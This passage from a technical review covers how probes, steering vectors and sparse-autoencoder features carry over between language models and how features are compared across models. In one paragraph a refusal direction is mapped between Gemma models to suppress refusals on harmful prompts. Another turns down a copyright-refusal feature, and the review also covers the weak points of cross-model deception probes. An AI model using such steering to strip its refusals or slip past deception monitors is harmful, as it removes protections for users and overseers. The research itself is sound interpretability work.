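The difference is large in some real models. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to transfer probes into Gemma, the probes reached at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86 to 91% under the probe rule. The steering rule reduced performance less when the target was Llama or Qwen.

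The identifiability theorem contains the same two rules. The output layer takes the dot product of each of its vectors with the activation, as a probe does, so these vectors transform by the inverse transpose of the map between activations. Lee, Weber and colleagues carry steering vectors between models by fitting a map between the two models' output vectors and applying it to the steering vectors. This amounts to using the probe rule for steering vectors, so it should work well only if the map is close to orthogonal, apart from overall scale. The strong correlations between the cosines in their models make that plausible.

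### Different coordinates and different content

A direction from model A can fail in model B for two reasons. In a coordinate failure, B encodes the same information as A but in different coordinates, as in the rotated model. A good enough map can fix this. In a content failure, B's activations don't contain the distinction that the probe detects. For example, if B gives a formal and an informal text the same activation, every function of that activation gives both texts the same score, so no map can help.

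A content failure can be hard to notice. Suppose model B represents whether a text is about law but not whether it is formal, and that 80% of formal texts and 20% of informal ones are about law. A map fitted on these texts will use the topic to predict formality. The transferred "formality" probe will detect legal topics and have an AUROC of 0.80 on similar texts, but it won't distinguish a formal love letter from an informal one.

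For steering, B's later layers also have to use the information, or the carried vector will have no effect.

To find out why a carried probe fails, an operator can train a new linear probe on labelled activations from B. If the new probe works, B has the information and the problem is the map. If it fails despite plenty of labels, a better map won't help, because the carried probe Nᵀw is itself a linear probe on B and can't outperform the best linear probe at that layer. B may still represent the concept at another layer, or in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect.

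## How much transfers once a map between two models is fitted?

A probe transferred to another model through a fitted map often keeps most of its ranking accuracy, even when the models come from different developers. Steering directions transfer less reliably, and a whole SAE needs further training before it is useful. The choice of texts used to fit the map matters a great deal, because the map can only capture how the two models correspond on those kinds of text.

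### Fitting and testing a map

To fit a map from model A to model B, researchers choose a layer in each, run the same unlabelled texts through both models and save the pairs of activations. They then look for the matrix M and the constant m that make this sum small:

sum over texts of ‖h_B − M h_A − m‖² + α‖M‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second is α times the sum of the squared entries of M, which discourages large entries. This method is called ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker applied it to 8,000 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut in half, for a total of 16,000 texts. They fitted the maps on 12,800 texts and used the other 3,200 to choose α and measure the fit. None of the texts came from the datasets they later used to test the probes.

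As with the weekday circles, a map with thousands of input coordinates can fit a few thousand activations almost perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common, so it has to be tested on texts that were not used to fit it.

The penalty also weakens the transfer of rare concepts, because it shrinks the slopes of coordinates that vary little over the fitting texts. Suppose a coordinate is identical in both models, so the correct slope is 1. Ridge regression gives it the slope S/(S + α), where S is the sum of the coordinate's squared deviations from its average over the fitting texts. With a penalty of α = 10, a coordinate that varies a lot (S = 1,000) gets a slope of 0.99, while one that hardly varies (S = 1) gets 0.09 and is almost lost in the map.

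The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in B's activations that the map predicts on new texts. A second test feeds the mapped activations into B's remaining layers and measures how well B still predicts the next token. The most relevant test for reusing a probe is to transfer it to B and compare it with one trained directly on B.

### Small and large models from one family

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They trained the maps in both directions together on about 180,000 web texts, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. The table gives the next-token loss, where lower is better, for each model alone and for hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

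| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Start small, finish large | Start large, finish small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues call this performance close to that of the original models, which overstates it. A hybrid that starts in Gemma 2B and finishes in 9B has a loss 0.92 higher than 9B alone, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 60% lower. For GPT-2, it is 27% lower. None of the hybrids does better than the small model alone.

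Mapping activations from the small model to the large one and back raised the loss by less than 1% in every family. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the training rewarded maps that undo each other, and such maps can preserve an activation without putting it in a form that the large model's later layers can use.

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to mapped activations from Pythia 160M. Probes on the full activation were about as accurate, averaged over eight datasets, as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used between 1 and 50 SAE features beat chance on most datasets without retraining, but did poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features, with labelled activations from the larger model, nearly closed the gap. The transferred features therefore contained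 the information, but the probes needed new weights to use it.

### Steering works for some languages and fails for others

Chen and colleagues also carried steering directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each direction was the mean difference between text in another European language and text in English, and the test was whether the model answered an English prompt in that language. These are the success rates for six of the 20 languages:

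| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the average falls from 54% to 29% in the 2B model and from 32% to 22% in the 9B model. Hardly any language is near the average, because most directions carried over either almost completely or very little.

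Some of this split comes from poor steering in the 9B model, whose own direction worked less than 10% of the time in nine languages. Chen and colleagues count French as perfect transfer because the carried direction did far better than the 9B model's own. They count Latvian, where both directions failed, as no transfer. But the same split appears in the 2B model, whose own direction worked at least 19% of the time in every language.

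The languages that transferred well tend to be the more common ones in the web text used to fit the map, as one would expect if the map had too few examples of the others. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their weaker results when steering chat models to follow formatting instructions. They computed the steering directions at the end of a chat prompt, just after special markers that never occur in ordinary web text.

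In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) had more success with the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They computed a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, mapped it to the other model, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the replies to harmful prompts were harmless. The mapped direction suppressed refusal about as well as the model's own, whether it was mapped from the smaller model to the larger or the reverse. On multiple-choice tests, steering the 9B model with directions from the 2B model also shifted its preferences much as its own directions did.

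Bello and colleagues' formula adds the map's constant to every transferred direction, although the steering rule leaves it out. This makes these results harder to interpret, because part of the effect could come from a shift unrelated to the behaviour. Bello and colleagues also mention that Oozeer and colleagues, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used nonlinear ones.

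### Moving a whole SAE to a wider model

Chen and colleagues also transferred entire SAEs by applying the two transfer rules to every feature. The transferred SAE gives the same output as mapping the large model's activation into the small model's space, running the small model's SAE on it, and mapping the result back.

A wider model can hold information that an SAE carried over from a narrower model cannot detect or write to. Suppose model A has two coordinates and model B has three. The downward map turns (x, y, z) into (x, y), and the upward map turns (x, y) into (x, y, 0). No feature carried from A to B can detect z or write to it, however many features the dictionary contains. In general, the carried directions span at most as many dimensions as the narrower model has. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so features carried from 2B to 9B miss at least 1,280 of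 the larger model's dimensions.

Without further training, the transferred SAEs worked poorly. The share of variance they left unexplained rose from 21% in the small model to 42% in the large one for Gemma, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2, and from 17% to 52% for Pythia.

Chen and colleagues offer the limit on dimensions as a partial explanation. Comparing their loss figures suggests that this limit plays a small part in two of the three families. Mapping the large model's activations down and back up is subject to the same limit because it passes through the same narrow space.

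| Increase in next-token loss | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, mapped down and back up | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Small model, with its own SAE | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Large model, with the carried SAE | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In Gemma, the first two increases in loss add up to nearly as much as the third, which comes from the carried SAE. In GPT-2, the first two add up to only 0.12, while the third is 0.96. This may be because the mapped-down activations differ slightly from the small model's real ones. The upward map can use those differences to recover the large model's activation, but the SAE was never trained to preserve them.

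A carried SAE is still a good starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, SAEs that started from carried weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than SAEs that started from random weights. This figure includes the compute for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not the compute for training the small model's SAE, which is about two thirds of what the large one's takes. The method therefore saves compute only for someone who already has the small SAE or needs both. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved.

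Some features transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure, such as a list of animals in place of a list of fruit. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, and semantic otherwise. Structural features in GPT-2 transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings.

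### Across three model families

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Sadeghi and Becker's Llama, Qwen and Gemma models come from three different developers, so they are a harder test. Three models give six ordered pairs, and with two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, there are 12 cases. In each case they compared what they carried over with the target model's own version:

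share of probing kept = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

share of steering kept = effect of carried mean difference / effect of own mean difference

| From → to | Truthfulness, probing | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probing | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
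| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and the mean differences kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect. Probing transferred better than steering in 11 of the 12 cases.

Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to count a share of at least 80% as strong and a share below 50% as weak. Only three of the 12 cases could be classified under that rule. Transfer from Llama to Gemma on truthfulness was strong for probing and weak for steering, and the two sentiment transfers into Qwen were strong for both. The other nine cases were inconclusive because steering fell between the two limits. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the advantage of probes as a tendency in these three models. The cases also overlap, since every model appears in eight of them,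 so a peculiarity of Gemma can affect most of the table.

### Why 65 to 79% is the more sober figure

The probing shares look high partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1. When a probe's AUROC is already near 1, the gap between the classes can shrink a lot before the AUROC falls much. The measure d′ from the earlier two-coordinate example has no upper limit. It is the gap between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, and the formula given there converts between AUROC and d′.

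Suppose the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. If the carried probe keeps two thirds of that d′, or 1.77, its AUROC is about 0.90, so it keeps 84% of the above-chance AUROC.

| | Own probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cases caught at 1% false positives | 63% | 29% |

The last row matters most to an operator because the probe there keeps 84% of its above-chance AUROC but catches fewer than half as many cases as the native probe at the same false-positive rate. This example assumes that the operator has reset the threshold for the new model.

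Measured by d′, Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65 to 79% of the native probes' performance. Probing still transferred better than steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. For their third concept, "unknown", the native probes' AUROCs were further below the maximum of 1, at 0.92 to 0.94. On that concept, the carried probes kept 82 to 92% of d′, while steering kept 30 to 79% of its effect.

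### Maps that fit the concept texts poorly

Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia sentences, 0.23 to 0.47 on the sentiment texts, and only 0.13 to 0.26 on the truthfulness texts. A map that misses more than three quarters of the variance can still transfer a probe well, because a probe depends on only one direction, while R² is measured across thousands. Steering may suffer more, because the map's errors can weaken the transferred direction or add unrelated components. Those components cause side effects that count toward the allowed limit without changing the behaviour.

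It is therefore unclear why steering transferred less well. The three models may represent truthfulness in the same way but use it differently in their later layers, or the maps may be poor on question-and-answer texts. Refitting the maps on unlabelled question-and-answer texts would help to distinguish these explanations, because a stronger steering effect would mean that the maps had been the problem.

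Sadeghi and Becker also tried a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, apart from changing their width. In 10 of the 12 cases, probes transferred about as well with this map as with the unrestricted one, keeping 80 to 95% of their above-chance AUROC. Much of the difference between models that matters to these probes is therefore a change of coordinates that a rotation can correct. The two exceptions were the sentiment transfers into Gemma, where probes kept 57% and 76% with the rotation and 86% and 91% with the unrestricted map.

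A carried direction can also steer the target model without resembling the target's own direction. In the same two transfers into Gemma, the carried mean difference pointed slightly away from Gemma's own in one case (cosine −0.17) and was nearly at right angles to it in the other (−0.02), but it still had 70 to 72% of the steering effect.

### Drawing on several layers at once

The maps so far each connect one layer to one other layer, but one model may spread over three layers what another does in one. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) therefore predict each layer of the target model from a weighted average of all the source model's layers. For layer 10 of the target, the weights might be 0.2 on layer 11 of the source, 0.5 on layer 12 and 0.3 on layer 13. A small network computes new weights for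 each text, and a second network with a nonlinear part converts the average into the target's coordinates.

They fitted such maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, the real target activation nearest to the predicted one came from the right prompt 81 to 85% of the time. When the map used only the source layer at the same relative depth, this fell to 69 to 76%. The difference was largest between models from different families.

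The gains for probes were smaller. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions and used each one to read another model's mapped activations. These are the average AUROCs:

| Map | Models of similar size | Larger model, smaller one's probe | Smaller model, larger one's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Nonlinear, one layer | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
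| Nonlinear, several layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

Using several layers added 0.03 to 0.04 to the AUROC in two of the three groups and almost nothing in the third. The AUROCs are low, but the maps did not necessarily lose much, since detecting wrong answers is hard for a native probe too. Calculating the share of performance kept would require comparing each AUROC with the probe's AUROC on its own model.

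The weak linear result doesn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker's. Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on one token position from each of about a thousand conversations, so they had fewer examples than coordinates, while Sadeghi and Becker had 12,800 examples.

### Comparing texts with shared anchors

Another approach avoids fitting a map. It describes each text by how similar its activation is to the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts:

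r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), cos(h(x), h(a₂)), …)

With 300 anchors, each text is represented by 300 numbers, regardless of the model's width. A probe trained on these numbers from one model can therefore run on the corresponding numbers from another.

A text with activation (2, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and 0.45 with two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The 90° rotation from the earlier example moves the text to (−1, 2) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the cosines stay the same. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 instead moves the text to (6, 1), and the cosines become 0.99 and 0.16. The method thus removes differences in rotation and overall scale, but not differences in how much a model stretches particular directions.

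Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports that a deception probe built on such similarities and trained on one model family had a mean AUROC of 0.933 on two other families. The mean was 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The second figure is more informative because, in the main experiments, the model lied under a role-play instruction and answered honestly when asked a short, direct question. A probe can separate those two kinds of prompt without detecting deception. Nyoma raises the same concern about a related test within one model.

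The role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could also tell them apart by length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, the lies still stood out on all 20 facts. But that test used a single Qwen model and a different measure, residual rank, which is how much of the pattern of activations lies outside its eight main directions. So it can't rule out that length helps the cross-family probe. The samples were also small, with some tests using only 12 facts per subject.

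### Are models converging on one representation?

The success of these maps is often linked to the bolder Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the hypothesis is that large models are converging on the same representations because they learn from vast amounts of data, and that this holds even between image models and text models.

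Sadeghi and Becker's results fit that idea. If models from three developers represent sentiment in similar ways, a map fitted on unrelated sentences should carry a sentiment probe between them, and it does. But a probe uses only one direction, so two models could pass this test and still differ in most other respects. Even on Wikipedia sentences, the linear maps left 30 to 52% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance could come from a nonlinear relationship between the models, and some from information that only one of them has.

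There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. Counterexamples by Nielsen and colleagues show that good performance alone doesn't make models converge. Something else has to, and shared training data is an obvious candidate. Bello and colleagues explicitly limit their hypothesis to models with the same data and tokenizer. Even that may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found only weak similarity between the token vectors of the Gemma 2 models. Chen and colleagues think the strongest version of universality is unlikely, but take their results as support for a weaker one, in which models trained on the same data share many features.

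Some of the evidence for a shared space is also weaker than it looks. Bello and colleagues tried to predict the writing directions of 16,384 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B from those of 16,384 features in 9B, pairing the features by their position in the dictionary. They took the total error of about 114 as strong evidence that the two sets are linearly related. But with 3,584 coordinates to predict from, least squares explains about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variance in 16,384 unrelated vectors. If each writing direction has length 1, as is usual, unrelated directions would give an error of √(0.78 × 16,384), or about 113. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices, perhaps because their random vectors were longer. Their steering results don't depend on this comparison.

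The same calculation shows why it is hard to measure convergence, the tendency of models to become more alike as they grow. With only 2,304 coordinates to predict from, the share explained by chance would be 14% instead of 22%, so wider models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Testing for convergence requires many models of different sizes and, for each pair, a baseline in which the texts are shuffled so that the activations no longer correspond. The transfer experiments compare a few models at a time, so they can show that models overlap, but not that the overlap increases with size.

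## Which sparse features are shared, and which belong to one model?

SAE features let researchers compare two models concept by concept, whereas a fitted map only measures how well one model's activations predict the other's. Most features that first seemed unique to one model have turned out to be artifacts of the method. The best candidates for real differences concern topics on which the models visibly behave differently, such as Chinese politics or requests for copyrighted text.

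### Matching features by when they are active

Features from two models have directions in different coordinate systems, so a cosine between them means little. Researchers can still compare when the features are active by running both models on the same text and recording each feature's value on every token. For each pair of features, one from each model, they compute the correlation between the recorded values. The correlation is 1 if the values rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. A feature's best match is the feature in the other model with the highest correlation.

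*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to compare Pythia 160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries information from earlier tokens mainly in a running state that it updates at every step, instead of using attention. The two models have the same tokenizer and training data, so their tokens pair up one to one. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and compared the features on a million tokens. They repeated the search with a second Pythia model, trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia.

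| Pythia's features compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The correlation between Pythia's features and their matches in Mamba averages 0.74, which is 0.26 short of 1. Training the SAE with a new seed accounts for 0.19 of that gap, training the model again adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with their match.

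The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia. A larger pool tends to contain a better match.

The correlation also depends on the kind of feature. Features with correlations near 1 were mostly simple, such as those for a single word, prefix or digit. Complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 with their matches, even when both features responded to the same theme, because the two responded most strongly to different examples. Features with very low correlations were usually uninterpretable.

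The figure was much lower for models from four different developers. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained separate SAEs on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The median best correlation between features of different models was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs on the same Qwen model. The change of model therefore accounts for more than half of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the four models share neither a tokenizer nor training data. Another is that Ognev and colleagues used one layer per model, while Wang and colleagues searched all layers.

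### What the rule counts as a match

Suppose a feature in model A is active on 200 of a million tokens, all of them in contracts, and always has the value 1 there. Model B's SAE instead has four features, for leases, loans, sales and employment contracts, each active on 50 of those tokens. For rare on-off features like these, the correlation is close to the number of tokens they have in common divided by the square root of the product of their counts:

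50 / √(200 × 50) = 0.5

If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.7, A's feature has no match in B, although the sum of B's four features reproduces it exactly. If B instead split contracts into two features with 100 tokens each, both would have a correlation of 0.71 with A's feature and count as matches.

The result also depends on which model the search starts from. All four of B's features have the same best match, A's contract feature. With a threshold of 0.4, these would count as four matches if features can be reused, but as one if each feature can be used only once.

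In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied strict filters to their matches. They removed repeated matches and features that were strongest on spaces, punctuation or padding. They also required the two features in a pair to share a keyword among their five strongest tokens. Then they tested whether the remaining features were arranged alike in both models. One test computes the distances between writing directions within each model and checks whether features close together in one model are also close in the other. Rotating a model's space doesn't change these distances, so the test needs no map between the models.

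A comparison of eight pairs of models, including two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Gemma 2, reported high similarity between middle layers. The similarity was greater than for random pairings, so chance doesn't explain it. But filtering the features raised the scores considerably. The scores describe only the features that passed the filters, so two models can arrange their matched features similarly and still have many features with no match.

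### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that they label as preliminary. The encoder reads both models' activations and produces a single list of feature values z. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations:

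ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A

ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

Each feature therefore has one value but two writing directions, d_A and d_B. If d_B has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of model B and looks exclusive to A. Researchers summarise this in one number:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_A‖ − ‖d_B‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

It is 1 for a feature that writes only to A, 0 for one that writes only to B, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long.

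*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the pretrained checkpoint of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty seemed to find 3,176 features that only the chat model had. The paper shows two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

It can shrink a weak writing direction to nothing. The penalty is λ times the feature's value times the summed lengths of its two directions. Take a feature with value 1 that is present in a model with strength s, and let n be the length of its writing direction there. Training minimises

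(s − n)² + λn

The best length is n = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the feature's strength in the pretrained checkpoint is 0.15, its direction there gets length 0. The relative norm is then 1, even though the checkpoint also has the feature.

The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicate features. One shared feature with value 1 and two directions of length 1 adds λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss. Two separate features, one for each model, also add λ + λ = 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1, among features supposedly exclusive to one model.

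To detect both problems, they found the scale at which each chat-only feature's contribution to the chat model best fit the checkpoint's activations, then divided it by the scale that best fit the chat model's own activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 features failed a version of this check that separates the two problems.

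Replacing the penalty with a form of TopK largely solved both problems. TopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction. It also limits how many features can be active at once, and a duplicated feature takes up two of those places instead of one. The new crosscoder had fewer features that looked exclusive to one model, but a larger number passed the check. These included features for false information, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of refusal.

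The count still depends on a cutoff. Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its relative norm is below 0.1 or above 0.9. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts on each token. The relative norms didn't form three clear groups, and the paper sets the cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7. By the formula above, at a relative norm of 0.7 the shorter direction is still 60% as long as the longer one.

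### Reserving features for each model

An ordinary crosscoder is also biased toward shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Even for the 500 most Llama-specific features, the Qwen decoder vector was typically still about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

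Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A's own features can't read from or write to B. In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 features were exclusive. Because the models' tokenizers differ, they extend a group of tokens from each model until the two groups spell the same text, and use the activation at the end of each group.

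They compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. These are the main exclusive features they report:

| Model | Feature | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda in answer to a question about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority |
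| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek model | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Similar to Qwen |

Turning down the Party feature made Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square more truthful. Turning down the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, but the model then mostly made up the requested text instead of reproducing it. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, so the method can find differences that nobody was looking for.

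To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder, and used it to carry the feature's writing direction across. They then steered each model with its version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the resulting behaviours were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and all the features in the table scored the maximum of 5.

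A high score can also come from a bad map. If the map loses the direction, steering has no effect in the second model, so the two models behave differently and the feature scores 5. Fitted maps often lose steering directions that are rare in the texts used to fit them. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score is a proxy.

Reserving features also produces false positives. If someone trained this crosscoder on two copies of the same model, training would probably still use the reserved features, because each could help reconstruct its own copy. The crosscoder would then label these features "exclusive" even though the models are identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble isolating features in preliminary comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version.

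They measured the problem on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary one but generally had a higher false-positive rate. Some of the false positives were shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. When most concepts are shared, even a low error rate can produce many false discoveries. If a method found all 102 exclusive concepts but mislabelled 5% of the 1,946 shared ones as exclusive, 97 of its 199 discoveries would be wrong.

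Nobody knows the false-positive rate for real models, because there is no list of their true concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive features didn't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

The features also vary between training runs. Across three seeds, the Party feature appeared every time, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared twice. Features for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, were also less reliable, and some were missing when a smaller share of the dictionary was exclusive. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that exclusive features in ordinary crosscoders tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

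### One dictionary for four models

If most features are shared, one dictionary should work for many models. Ognev and colleagues trained such a dictionary, SharedSAE, on their four models. It has 32,768 features and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. For each token, the method scales the four models' feature values to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Without the scaling, Gemma's values would almost entirely determine which features are kept, because its activations are far larger. In half of the training steps, the method selects features using the values from one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works later with any single model. The loss is also lower when one model's feature values can be used to reconstruct another model's activation.

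When each model selected its own features, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The median correlation between a shared feature's values in different models was 0.785, compared with 0.43 for the best-matching features from separate SAEs on the same text.

Part of this agreement arises because the training loss rewards it. Ognev and colleagues therefore also trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On new text, the added models reached 98% of the explained variance of their own SAEs, with the same median correlation of 0.785. The new encoder also learned from the other models' selections, but it is linear up to the final selection, so it could succeed on new text only if the added model's activations contained much of the same information in linear form.

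A feature can respond to the same texts in two models and still affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature by its effect on the output, and these scores had a mean correlation of only 0.48 between models.

Ognev and colleagues also looked for features that only one model used. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed to qualify, because only one model selected each of them on at least 0.1% of tokens. That threshold is just 20 tokens, so a feature that all four models use about equally often can reach it in one model and fall short in the other three by chance. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 of the 1,397 still qualified. Of the rest, 497 turned out to be shared and 593 fell below the threshold in every model.

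The larger sample brought the total to 1,144 candidates. Most had values that correlated well between models whenever the joint selection included them. Ognev and colleagues examined the other 66 using feature values from before the selection step. Of these, 41 responded in other models and one responded weakly. That left 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, 21 of which belonged to Gemma.

This is good evidence that many apparent differences come from thresholds and selection rules. It doesn't show that only 0.07% of what these models represent is specific to one of them, because the training favours features that work for all four models and may leave model-specific content out of the dictionary. The 20% of the variance that SharedSAE doesn't explain could include a lot of that content.

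### One SAE in a shared space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, build a shared space and then train an ordinary SAE in it. Each model has its own linear adapter into a space with 3,072 coordinates and another back out, and all models use the same two small networks in between. Training brings the activations of different models on the same text close together, while keeping enough information to rebuild each original activation. Kim and colleagues built the space with Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. Their SAE is a TopK SAE with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

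They measured agreement between two models by the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. The averages for the six pairs were between 0.59 and 0.61. If two models have x of their 32 active features in common, they have 64 − x different features between them, so an overlap of 0.6 means

x / (64 − x) = 0.6

x = 24

The two models thus share 24 of their 32 features. By chance, they would share about 0.03. The other eight in each model can't differ because of SAE seeds, since both models use the same SAE. Some may differ because they are close to the cutoff. If the 32nd strongest feature has the value 0.51 and the 33rd has 0.50, a tiny error in an adapter can swap them.

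Kim and colleagues then added OLMo 2 7B by fitting only its two adapters. The SAE had never been trained on OLMo's activations, yet OLMo's overlap with the other four models was 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as the overlap among those four. Probes trained in the shared space for nine properties also worked on OLMo without changes, with a mean AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original four models. The bias probe did worse on OLMo, with an AUROC of 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on the original four.

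The reconstruction of OLMo's activations was less successful:

| OLMo's activation replaced with | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Output of an SAE trained on OLMo alone | 0.128 |
| Output of the shared SAE | 0.398 |
| Zeros | 4.485 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as 93.8% of the utility of OLMo's own SAE, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. That scale is generous, because using zeros does enormous damage. The shared SAE lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 33%, while OLMo's own SAE lowers it by 12%. One likely reason for the gap is that OLMo has 4,096 coordinates, more than the shared space can hold.

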